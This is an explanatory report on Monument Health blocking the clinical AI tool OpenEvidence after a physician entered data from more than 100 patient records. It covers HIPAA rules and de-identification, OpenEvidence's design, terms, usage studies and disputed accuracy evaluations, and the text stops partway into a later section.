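# Monument Health's block on OpenEvidence after a physician entered patient records

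## What happened at Monument Health

Monument Health, a system of hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked access to the AI tool OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into it. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' medical questions by searching and summarising published research. This account comes from ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (6 November 2026), a short news article that relays reporting by STAT, a US health and medicine news outlet.

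Monument Health restricted OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had been entering patient records into it. Patrick Woodard, the health system's chief information officer, then faced objections. ICT&health credits STAT by name only for the objections, though the rest of its account presumably comes from STAT too. It does not identify the objectors or give their reasons. They were most likely clinicians who had just lost a tool they used, but this is a guess.

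A doctor used OpenEvidence, a website designed to help with clinical decisions, for that purpose. The concerns are what patient information the doctor may have entered and whether Monument Health had any arrangement with the company that runs the site. Nothing in this account involves a hacker, a public leak or harm to a patient. Some other hospitals have built OpenEvidence into their patient record software, so a block was not Monument Health's only option.

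### The health system

Monument Health, based in Rapid City, South Dakota, has 5 hospitals, more than 40 clinics and specialty centres, and over 6,300 physicians and caregivers, according to its autumn news releases (Monument Health, 2026). They serve 14 communities across western South Dakota and eastern Wyoming. One release, dated 11 September, lists 38 clinics and over 5,000 staff, but these figures are probably left over from an older text, since releases from a few days before and after it give the higher ones. The American Hospital Association's profile, *Monument Health*, describes the system as the largest health care provider in western South Dakota. Nearly 500,000 people live in its service area, and the profile describes the population as very rural, with limited access to care elsewhere.

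Compared with those numbers, 100 records is not many. A busy outpatient doctor can see 100 patients in about a week. ICT&health does not give the period, so the records could come from a few days of habitual use or a couple of years of occasional use.

Monument Health (2026) announced on 14 April that its employees already used more than a dozen generative AI applications inside its patient record software, and that its clinicians used them more than the national average for major health systems with the same software. Woodard, who holds a medical degree, argued in that announcement that patients in the Black Hills, the region around Rapid City, deserve the care they would get at a major academic centre. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Monument Health CIO on upskilling staff for AI future*, he described plans to automate routine work such as insurance verification, and to extend "ambient"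 AI, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, to more specialties and eventually to nurses. A general dislike of AI is a poor explanation for the block, because Woodard had been promoting the technology in public only months before he faced the objections.

### The law and the software

The law at issue is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), along with the federal health department's rules under it. The privacy rule limits who may use and share patient information, and for what purposes. The security rule requires safeguards for electronic patient information, and the breach notification rule sets out whom an organisation must tell after a breach.

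HIPAA applies only to particular organisations, so it ordinarily doesn't cover a diagnosis that a patient types into a consumer chatbot herself. The main organisations it binds are called covered entities, and Monument Health is one of them. Covered entities are health plans, clearing houses (companies that convert billing data from one format to another) and health care providers that bill electronically, as practically every hospital does.

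Under HIPAA, a covered entity's workforce includes employees, volunteers, trainees and anyone else who works under its direct control, paid or unpaid. If a workforce member gives patient information to an outsider in the course of the job, the law generally treats the organisation as having disclosed it, so a hospital can be legally responsible for what one of its doctors types into an outside service.

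Many doctors who treat patients in American hospitals run their own practices and aren't hospital employees. They have permission to admit and treat patients there, and each is usually a covered entity in his or her own right. ICT&health refers only to "a physician", without saying whether Monument Health employed them. If it did, the law treats anything the physician sent to OpenEvidence as sent by Monument Health. If the physician was independent, responsibility is harder to assign.

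Protected health information (PHI) is health information held by a covered entity or its contractor that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to identify one. A business associate agreement (BAA) is the contract HIPAA requires before an outside company may receive PHI to handle on a covered entity's behalf.

Both terms appear in a notice that another health system, MaineHealth, shows people before they reach the tool. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* says that MaineHealth has no BAA with OpenEvidence and has tried to negotiate one without reaching acceptable terms. It adds that the agreement an individual user can accept with OpenEvidence does not cover MaineHealth's data. A link below lets users proceed to the tool anyway. MaineHealth had the same worry that Monument Health seems to have had, and dealt with it by telling staff what not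 to type. The notice doesn't show what agreements Monument Health had.

Monument Health keeps patient records in an electronic health record (EHR), a software system that stores diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and doctors' notes. Its EHR comes from Epic, a large American vendor. OpenEvidence is a different kind of software, a clinical decision support tool, which gives clinicians information or suggestions for decisions about patients. An older, simpler example of such a tool is the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic.

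A decision support tool can run inside the EHR or apart from it. At the University of Texas Medical Branch, OpenEvidence went live within the EHR in March 2026, and clinicians sign in with their work credentials instead of creating a separate account (UTMB, 2026). A doctor elsewhere can open OpenEvidence in a browser tab, with an account the hospital does not know about. Monument Health had to discover the physician's use, which suggests something like the browser tab, although ICT&health does not describe how the physician reached the tool.

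### "Entered" or "involving"

ICT&health describes the physician's conduct in two ways that are not equivalent. It reports in its opening sentence that the physician "had entered information from more than 100 patient records" into the platform. Two paragraphs later, it reports that the physician had turned to OpenEvidence for help with clinical decisions "involving information from" the same number of records.

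Suppose a doctor is treating a 71-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys. She reads his chart, then asks OpenEvidence which blood thinner is safest in severe kidney disease. Her decision involves information from his record, but almost none of the record has left the hospital, and nobody at OpenEvidence could identify him from the question. If she instead pastes in his whole admission note, with his name, date of birth and record number, and asks for a treatment plan, her decision still involves information from his record, but now an outside company has all or much of that record.

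The second wording fits a copied note and a short question equally well. The first fits a copied note much better, though it could loosely cover a short question too, since "severe kidney disease" did come from the chart. If the physician was copying notes, "more than 100" is the number of people whose identifiable information went to another company. If the physician was asking short questions, it is the number of charts the questions drew on, and possibly no patients were exposed.

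To count more than 100 records, Monument Health probably needed more than ordinary network logs, which record that a computer visited a website but usually not what the user typed there. It may have used the physician's query history, the physician's own account, or monitoring software that inspects outgoing text. Alternatively, an investigator could have matched visits to OpenEvidence against EHR logs, which record who opens which chart and when. That would produce a count of records "involved" without establishing that anything identifiable went into the tool.

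"Entered" is still the more likely reading. It comes first in the article, and it better explains the block, since a health system enthusiastic about AI would have had little reason to shut off a tool over general questions about blood thinners. This reading is tentative, however, because ICT&health was condensing another outlet's reporting, and its two phrases may both paraphrase a single sentence in STAT. Even if "entered" is correct, "information from" a record could mean one laboratory value or the entire file.

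### Facts still missing

ICT&health's summary of the incident leaves a good deal open, and STAT may have reported more. Monument Health's news releases dated between 1 September and 14 October 2026 deal with heart-care awards, flu clinics, school athletics and the like, and do not mention OpenEvidence. These are the gaps that matter most:

- The date of the block. The article of 6 November gives only the latest day on which it could have happened. The dates of the physician's use are missing too.
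- How Monument Health found out. A routine audit, a colleague's complaint and a remark by the physician are all possible, and each would imply something different about how much similar use goes unnoticed.
- What the physician entered. Names and record numbers would raise a different legal problem from an age and a diagnosis.
- Whether any agreement covered the entries. Monument Health could have had a BAA with OpenEvidence, or the physician could have accepted one online as an individual, or there could have been none. ICT&health does not state that Monument Health had forbidden the tool beforehand, or that it had approved it.
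- Whether Monument Health notified the patients or the federal health department, or concluded that it had no duty to.
- What happened to the physician, and whether he or she was an employee.
- How far the block reached. ICT&health writes in one place that Monument Health "blocked access" and in another that access "was restricted". A block on the hospital network leaves a doctor's own phone untouched, while an order to stop using the tool applies to every device.

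Some of these details may never become public. A hospital has little reason to disclose a personnel matter, and whether it must announce such an incident depends on legal conclusions that Monument Health would have reached in private, at least at first.

### The questions the incident raises

The first question is whether the physician entered protected health information (PHI). If nothing the physician typed could identify a patient, OpenEvidence received no PHI, and Monument Health has very little to answer for under HIPAA.

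If some of the information could identify patients, whether the physician was permitted to share it depends largely on whether a valid BAA was in place and who had the authority to accept one. A doctor who clicked "agree" on a web page may have believed in good faith that this completed the paperwork. MaineHealth's notice shows that at least one health system does not accept that for its own data.

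Sharing PHI without permission may be a breach, which HIPAA defines as a use or disclosure that the law does not permit and that compromises the privacy or security of the PHI. If this incident was a breach, Monument Health had to notify people. Otherwise, the matter could end inside the organisation.

Whether Monument Health was right to block the tool depends only partly on whether a breach occurred. A hospital can have good reason to block a tool without a breach, and a block can be wrong even after one if it harms patients more than it protects them or merely moves doctors onto their own phones. The alternatives have also changed since the story appeared. On 4 December 2026, Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reported that the company was offering health systems free organisation-wide deployments. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise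 Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, adds that the offer includes support for an institution-level BAA. Monument Health made its decision at least four weeks before that offer.

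## How OpenEvidence works, how doctors use it and how accurate it is

OpenEvidence was free to individual clinicians well before its December offer to hospitals. Most users found it themselves, and the way the tool works gives them a reason to enter patient details.

### From question to answer

New users have to prove that they are clinicians, but their hospitals have no part in the process. Sign-up requires an NPI, the unique number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which relays reporting by NBC News. OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) also requires a name, an email address, a profession and a specialty.

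A doctor might ask OpenEvidence which blood thinner, and at what dose, suits a patient with an irregular heartbeat and poor kidney function. The software searches a library of medical publications for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Its advantage over an ordinary chatbot that relies only on its training is that the answer is based on retrieved documents, which the doctor can open to check it.

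OpenEvidence's library holds 35 million publications, according to Paragi's *OpenEvidence* (2026), a personal assessment for doctors and trainees in Louisiana. It includes the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA journals, along with the treatment guidelines that most American cancer doctors follow. The company says that a central program routes each question to one of more than 160 specialised models, and that the system rejects any answer it cannot link to a source. Paragi notes that nobody outside the company has published a technical audit of this.

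In July 2026, OpenEvidence added a feature that grades the cited literature as the answer appears, from A for strong evidence to D for minimal evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*).

An answer with a good grade and a real citation can still be wrong. The model can misread a trial, or apply it to a patient whom the trial would have excluded. Iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language site about medical AI, reports that an editorial in JAMA made a similar argument in October, that a reference does not guarantee that the answer interprets it correctly or that it fits the patient.

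### Why doctors add the patient's details

For atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, the standard dose of the common blood thinner apixaban is 5 mg twice a day. The US label halves that dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level (a blood test of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. With a creatinine level of 1.7, an 82-year-old should get the lower dose, but a 71-year-old of average weight should get the full dose.

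If a doctor enters a patient's age, weight and creatinine, OpenEvidence can return a dose instead of a general rule that the doctor then has to apply. Adding a previous stomach bleed, or a second drug that interacts with the first, changes the literature the software needs to look for. Anupam Jena, a Harvard physician and economist who studies OpenEvidence queries, told NBC News that doctors ask about a particular patient, with a given condition and perhaps several others, and want to know the right treatment. beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* reproduces the passage.

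Doctors don't need a patient's name or record number to work out a dose of apixaban. But copying a whole admission note is quicker than retyping six values from it, and the copied text often includes the name.

Some newer functions also require much more than six values. A photograph in Hughes shows a homepage button for writing a "prior auth letter", which asks an insurer to approve a treatment. The letter must identify the patient by the time it reaches the insurer. Paragi lists a function called Visits, which transcribes the whole consultation and drafts the note. A doctor used to these functions may see little difference between using them and pasting a chart into the search box.

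The same photograph shows the words "HIPAA Compliant" directly under that box. A busy doctor could easily read them as permission, but whether they are depends on the BAA behind them. The company previously warned users, in the footer of a web page with a 2025 copyright notice, that questions and other inputs "are not covered by HIPAA" and told them to keep PHI out. A doctor who joined early could have seen both messages.

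### Free to doctors, paid for by advertisers

OpenEvidence is free for clinicians, and drug and medical-device companies pay to advertise on it. In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises that advertisers cannot influence the answers and that the system that displays advertisements is separate from the one that writes the answers. Outsiders have no obvious way to test these promises.

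OpenEvidence appeals to advertisers because every user is a verified clinician, most can prescribe, and many are deciding on a treatment at that moment. Investors have valued the company accordingly. Boing Boing put its value at $12 billion in May 2026, up from $1 billion a year earlier. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), an article in the Swedish business outlet Realtid, reports that it had reached $15 billion by October. Paragi estimates that the $12 billion figure was about 120 times yearly revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $100 million.

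Free access also explains how the tool got into hospitals that had never chosen it. When a hospital buys software, somebody has to approve the invoice, and security staff and lawyers usually review the product and contract first. A free account has no invoice to prompt that review. Paragi writes that adoption "bypassed institutional review at most hospitals", and advises trainees never to enter PHI unless their institution has an active BAA. If Monument Health had never reviewed OpenEvidence before it found the physician's entries, it was in the same position as many other hospitals.

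Price matters most to practices with little money for alternatives. Doctors in smaller practices, especially rural ones, told The New York Times that the technology had won them over. One of them, Ben Long of Corinth, Mississippi, first asked OpenEvidence factual questions and now treats it as a "thought partner". Much of the area Monument Health serves is also rural, but its doctors work for a large organisation.

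### What the company may do with a question

OpenEvidence's terms of use, dated 6 May 2025, and its privacy policy govern what happens to a query after the doctor has read the answer.

OpenEvidence's terms give the company a perpetual, transferable licence over "User Content", which includes text, images and reports that users submit. The company may copy, host, adapt and sell this content for any purpose consistent with its privacy policy. It is not entirely clear whether a typed question counts as User Content, because much of the clause seems written for discussion forums. On a plain reading, a pasted admission note would count.

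A separate clause lets the company collect data from users' questions and sell it to third parties, so long as the data is "non-personal" and the company does not pass on personal information about its users. One stated purpose is to find customers who might want similar products.

OpenEvidence's terms make the doctor responsible for patient details. They recommend removing anything that could identify a person before submitting those details. A user who submits protected health information (PHI) anyway confirms having obtained every necessary consent, including from the patient and the employer. Very few doctors would have asked either for consent before looking up a dose. A covered entity that sends PHI also agrees that OpenEvidence's business associate agreement (BAA) will govern it.

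The privacy policy is more reassuring, at least as summarized by Wyse, a website that reviews AI tools. According to that summary, the company does not share users' questions or conversations or train its models on PHI. It does collect query data to run the service, and Wyse's *openevidence review* also lists device identifiers and cookies.

A promise not to share questions seems to conflict with a right to sell data from prompts. The two are compatible if the company sells only statistics, such as how many heart specialists asked about a certain drug last month. Or the privacy policy may be newer, and the company may not have updated the terms to match.

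Going by these accounts, neither document rules out matching advertisements to the question. The advertising policy lists "contextual advertising", which normally means advertisements matched to the page's content, among the forms the company accepts. A question about blood thinners could bring up an advertisement for one without anyone needing to know who the patient was.

### What clinicians ask

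The best evidence on use is a JAMA study by Vishal Patel and colleagues, published on 15 October 2026. It examined about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Iamedicale reports that 90% of users returned the following month.

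The study had federal funding. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its journals to the company. These ties are less of a concern because the study counted and sorted questions rather than judging the quality of the answers.

The researchers used a language model to sort the queries. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of them, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Treatment and management made up about a third of queries and diagnosis 13.9%. The rest included general clinical knowledge, searches for studies or guidelines, teaching materials, and administrative jobs such as insurance appeal letters. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), a family physician's blog post on the study, describes the 51.9% as queries tied to a specific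 patient care decision. In the spring, Jena had given NBC News a figure of 60%, based on an earlier look at 90 million queries.

About half of all use starts from a real patient. The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty, and was highest in emergency medicine. Among surgeons, 70% of queries were not about surgery. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar field has more reason to describe the case in full and is less able to spot a bad answer.

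The averages help put Monument Health's number in proportion. The 952,008 clinicians in the study asked 271 million questions, or about 285 each. If half of those concerned a specific patient's care, the average clinician asked about 140 such questions. Heavy users pull that average up, and several questions may concern one patient. Even so, a physician whose questions drew on more than 100 records would be a fairly ordinary user of OpenEvidence, though one who pasted in more than 100 identifiable notes might not be.

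Common Sense Family Doctor's account of the JAMA study does not include a count of queries that contained names, dates of birth or record numbers, so it is unclear how often clinicians paste in identifying details. The 51.9% figure does not measure this, since a question about a specific patient's care can be asked without identifying the patient.

Indirect evidence suggests that some queries contain details that could identify patients. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) sampled real OpenEvidence questions from a week in June 2026. They excluded questions that might contain protected health information, then had a language model rewrite the rest to remove anything identifying. They probably would not have needed both steps if doctors reliably left such details out. Their description of the filter does not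 include the number of questions it removed.

The editorial accompanying the JAMA study, quoted by Common Sense Family Doctor, notes that Patel and colleagues also did not assess whether the answers were right, whether clinicians found them useful, or how they affected patients. They could not tell whether a question was asked during a consultation or the evening before.

OpenEvidence answers in seconds, and that speed is probably a large part of its appeal. Around 2000, researchers observed 103 family physicians and recorded 1,101 questions that came up during patient care. The doctors looked for answers to only 36% of them, spent under two minutes on average, and consulted a computer just ten times. A smaller study in 2022 found that online resources could answer 93% of clinical questions, but that finding the answer took more than five minutes for 32% of questions. According to Common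 Sense Family Doctor, which describes both studies, that is too slow to be useful when a patient is waiting.

Physicians' use of AI in general has also risen. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of the 1,692 physicians used AI professionally at the start of the year, double the share in 2023. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024. When asked what would help adoption, 86% rated assurances about data privacy as important.

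Doximity, an online network for doctors that has AI products of its own, found in a survey that more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) covered the survey in August. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that by November more than half used it every day. According to Doximity's headline, few had clear rules for it.

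Estimates of how many doctors use OpenEvidence alone vary by source. The company claims that more than 40% of US physicians use it daily, but Paragi could find no published definition of "daily use". Press reports have put the share of doctors who use it at two-thirds. The JAMA study's figure of 556,200 physicians is a firmer basis for an estimate because it counts verified accounts. The United States has roughly a million practising physicians, so about half of them would have tried OpenEvidence at least once by June 2026.

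### The Nature Medicine comparison

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026 in which OpenEvidence performed poorly. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a reference work that hospitals have long subscribed to, against the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

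The first of three tests used 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, which measures how closely answers match what clinicians would want. The third used 100 real queries, stripped of identifying details, that physicians had put to a general-purpose model in the course of their work. Twelve US clinicians graded the answers to these queries for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians graded each answer.

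The general models did better on all three. The specialised tools did only about as well as the free AI summary at the top of a Google search, according to *Open Evidence*, a page on the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki. *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak's news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports which models did better but not their scores, so it does not show how large the lead was.

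OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its first complaint was that general models may have been trained on the MedQA and HealthBench questions and their answers. The journal's peer reviewers had already raised this problem, and Oermann's group added the 100 real queries in response. The complaint is strong against the first two tests, particularly as a panel of three AI models had assessed the answers, but much weaker against the test using real queries.

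The company's position on MedQA has not been consistent, however. In September, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company's new Darwin model had scored 100% on the same test. If contamination makes MedQA a poor way to show that general models are good, the same is true for Darwin.

The 100 queries drew objections too. UpToDate's publisher called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and the researchers had released their grading rubric and some sample questions but not the whole set. The queries came from the hospital's own version of ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues note that doctors may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different sorts of question, so the test may favour tools like ChatGPT.

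OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the NYU researchers had asked to use its software for their own medical AI and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the group stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as required. The allegation, if true, would give the researchers a motive, but it would not explain why 12 clinicians who could not see which system they were grading preferred the others.

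### Newer evaluations and who paid for them

Feng and colleagues got the opposite result within weeks. They showed 149 practising physicians pairs of answers to 620 real questions from OpenEvidence, matched to each physician's specialty, and asked which answer was better. OpenEvidence's competitors were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The main measure was the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

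OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points on accuracy, while Claude and Gemini scored close to zero and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, less accurate 14.7% of the time, and about equal the rest of the time. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was on the quality of its sources, as one would expect of a company that licenses the leading journals.

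OpenEvidence ran the survey for this study, collected the data and, as Spichak notes, paid the physicians, though none of the authors is affiliated with the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. Slightly over half of the participants already had an OpenEvidence account. Feng and colleagues found that non-users also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin.

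The ratings are rough. The median physician took 127 seconds to submit a comparison, which is not long to read two detailed answers, let alone check them. When two physicians rated the same pair, their agreement beyond what chance would produce was between 23% and 38% on most measures. The paper calls this moderate to high, though statisticians more often call it fair.

Each side won on questions taken from its own kind of tool, which may explain much of the disagreement but probably not all of it. Feng and colleagues also tested 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence, and OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. In the NYU study, the general models won on HealthBench, but with AI models as judges. The choice of judge may matter as much as the choice of question, because Feng and colleagues found that AI judges ranked the systems quite differently from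 physicians and that GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers.

OpenEvidence scored much lower on a harder test. In a preprint described by Paragi, it was given specialist board examination questions, each with ten possible answers. At best, it got 34% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. It also never replied that it did not know, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the system declines to answer when it lacks a source. The result predates the models that OpenEvidence released in September, and few questions on a ward resemble exam questions with ten options.

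OpenEvidence (2026) announced in July that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study, which the company calls independent, had chosen its tool over all other AI chatbots combined. Doctors can prefer a tool for its speed or layout, so their preference doesn't establish that its answers are more accurate.

None of these evaluations measured patient outcomes. Common Sense Family Doctor describes the nearest equivalent, a small 2025 study in which physicians reviewed OpenEvidence's recommendations for five primary care patients with common chronic conditions. They rated the advice highly for clarity and relevance but found that it mostly reinforced what the doctor already planned to do. Paragi reports scores of 3.75 out of 4 for relevance and 1.95 for effect on the decision, from what looks like the same study.

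Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, thinks a reference work shouldn't be held to that standard, since nobody expects proof that a textbook saves lives. He looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for difficult cases. The textbook comparison seems fair for looking up a dose, but less so when a doctor describes a patient and asks what to do, as clinicians did in a large share of the 271 million questions.

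## When information about a patient is legally protected

When a doctor describes a patient to OpenEvidence, HIPAA protects the description only if it could identify the patient. The regulations give fairly exact criteria for deciding whether it could.

### The definition

Section 160.103 of the HIPAA regulations defines protected health information (PHI) by narrowing a broader category twice.

Health information is the broadest category. It includes anything, spoken or recorded, that a health care provider, health plan, employer, school or similar body creates or receives and that relates to a person's health, care or payment for care. It is "individually identifiable" if it identifies the person or if there is a reasonable basis to believe someone could use it to do so. Protected health information (PHI) is individually identifiable health information in any medium, with a few exclusions.

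Guidance from HHS, the federal health department, lists three exclusions from the definition of protected health information: education records, certain student records, and employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer. NIST, the federal standards institute, reproduces a version of the definition that also excludes information about people who died more than 50 years ago. These exclusions probably don't apply to a hospital's records about its current patients.

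Information is protected health information (PHI) only if it both relates to health and identifies someone. A phone book identifies people but isn't PHI because it contains nothing about their health. Nor is a report that a health plan's members are 45 years old on average, because it identifies nobody, even though it is drawn from members' records. Very little health information is needed, though. HHS counts a name as PHI if it appears with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic, even without a diagnosis.

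### Two methods of de-identification

HIPAA does not restrict the use of de-identified information. But under section 164.514, a covered entity may treat health information as de-identified only if it has used one of two methods. A doctor's own belief that nobody could identify the patient does not satisfy either method.

The Safe Harbor method requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier:

- names
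- places smaller than a state, including most ZIP codes
- dates related to the person, apart from the year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and comparable images
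- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

These identifiers must be removed whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. Partial identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, must also be removed. The covered entity must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge, which is more than a suspicion.

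Under the other method, Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must find and document that the risk is "very small" that the expected recipient could identify the patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical limit for that risk and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. It notes that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while a full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

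An expert may keep a detail that Safe Harbor would remove, or make it less precise, for example by replacing an exact age with a five-year range. Expert review suits a research database, but a doctor with one question and a patient waiting can't use it unless the hospital has already had an expert approve a standard process.

### One question in three versions

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and comes into hospital with pneumonia. Her doctor wants to know whether to stop the drug. The doctor could ask a general question, describe the case or paste in the note:

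- General question: Should patients with rheumatoid arthritis stop methotrexate while they have pneumonia?
- Case description: A 58-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate 15 mg weekly. She has pneumonia and a creatinine of 1.6. Should she stop the methotrexate?
- Pasted note: Ellen Marsh, born 4 March 1968, record number 4471902, admitted 12 October 2026 with fever and cough. (The rest of the admission note follows, then the same question.)

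The general question is not PHI. A real patient prompted it, but it contains no information about her.

The case description is health information that the doctor took from a particular patient's record. An age under 90, a diagnosis, a dose and an undated test result are not on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers, so the description is not PHI if the doctor has no actual knowledge that it could identify the patient.

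The pasted note is PHI because it links the patient's diagnosis to her name, birth date, admission date and record number. Deleting only the name would not change this, because the note would still fail Safe Harbor if it contained any one of the other three.

However, a case description might still count as PHI, because OpenEvidence knows which doctor is asking and when. HHS does not explicitly require removing the names of health care providers, but a doctor's name and the time of a question suggest roughly where and when the patient received care. A strict reader could argue that the company has received a place and a date. That reading would make nearly every case description PHI, which HHS probably did not intend for a method it describes as simple.

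### Harder cases

Rare diseases are the hardest cases, especially in a region as thinly populated as Monument Health's. A doctor can mention South Dakota but must leave out "Rapid City" or the name of a county. The Safe Harbor list does not include diagnoses, but a diagnosis can still identify someone if only one person in the area has it and people know who that is.

HHS gives the example of a patient who has an unusually large number of children in one birth. If the media reported the birth and the hospital knew about the reports, the record would fail Safe Harbor even without a name. By the same reasoning, a patient whose rare cancer a Rapid City newspaper had covered would be identifiable from the diagnosis and the state. A record of an equally rare cancer that nobody had written about would probably pass, because a stranger would have no published report to link it to the patient.

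The regulations set a population threshold only for ZIP codes. A record may keep the first three digits if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. HHS lists 17 areas that were too small in the 2000 census, of which four are in Wyoming and none are in South Dakota. HHS also warns hospitals to use newer figures where they exist.

Exact dates are much easier to judge. "Admitted 12 October 2026" fails because it gives the day and month, whereas "admitted in 2026" passes. The same rule applies to the date of a blood test. Laboratory results usually come with dates, so anyone copying them would have to remove the day and month.

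For a 93-year-old patient, the doctor has to write "90 or older" and cannot give a year of birth that reveals the age. This rarely matters medically. For example, the reduced dose of apixaban depends partly on whether the patient is at least 80, so "90 or older" is just as useful as 93.

Another common case is a note whose header the doctor has deleted. The patient's name, birth date and record number are gone, but the text still includes "daughter Karen sorts her pills and drives her in from Sturgis". The note is still PHI because Safe Harbor's list of identifiers includes a relative's name and the town where the patient lives, which is evidently Sturgis. Safe Harbor makes no exception for free text, so any recognisable identifier has to be removed wherever it appears. The doctor could write "her daughter sorts her pills" without losing any useful information.

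HHS is less strict about ambiguous text. "Newark, NJ" may stay in an intake note if it stands alone and could be the patient's address, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident.

### How often software misses identifiers

A hospital could try using software to remove identifiers before a question reaches an outside tool. Recent tests suggest that such software catches most identifiers but rarely all of them.

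*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, mostly dates. Two programs built to find identifiers caught 75.9% and 80.1% of them. The lower-scoring program normally uses a list of each patient's real details, which the researchers withheld so that every system had the same information. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model that best balanced catching identifiers with leaving other text alone, found 96.0%. In one representative run it missed 211, about two per note.

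Sixty-one of those 211 were local identifiers, such as the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH", and the names of its buildings. Once the researchers told the model to look for these, it missed only 13 of them. An expert also reviewed 49 passages that the models had removed but the human annotators had not marked, and judged all of them to be PHI.

Those results depend on a strict standard. Palacios and colleagues count hospital abbreviations under the catch-all at the end of the Safe Harbor list, and they also count staff names, which HHS does not explicitly require anyone to remove. Some of the misses might therefore be legally harmless.

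A layered system did better on nursing notes. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical text and a general language model that ran on a single workstation, so that no text left the building. The system missed 10 of 889 identifiers, against 35 for an established model from Stanford and Penn. But only a little over half of the passages it flagged were identifiers, so it deleted a lot of text unnecessarily. Those deletions might be acceptable in a research archive, but deleting a drug name from a clinical question could spoil the answer.

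The same system found 95.3% of identifiers in discharge summaries that Burkin had made by filling the blanks in anonymised summaries with invented details. Nearly all the identifiers it missed were names in places where the surrounding text gave little clue to what had been there. It is hard to know how close to 95.3% the system would come on real summaries.

Burkin also used a set of 1,051 invented clinical search queries, which resemble what a doctor might type into OpenEvidence more closely than a discharge summary does. The main systems already scored close to the maximum on these during development. However, a language model wrote the queries, and they are probably tidier than what a tired doctor would paste in.

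A filter's accuracy at one hospital is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. Burkin cites an earlier test in which a model trained on other notes found 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Monument Health would need to test any filter on its own notes, with its own abbreviations and place names, before relying on it.

### Identifying patients from what is left

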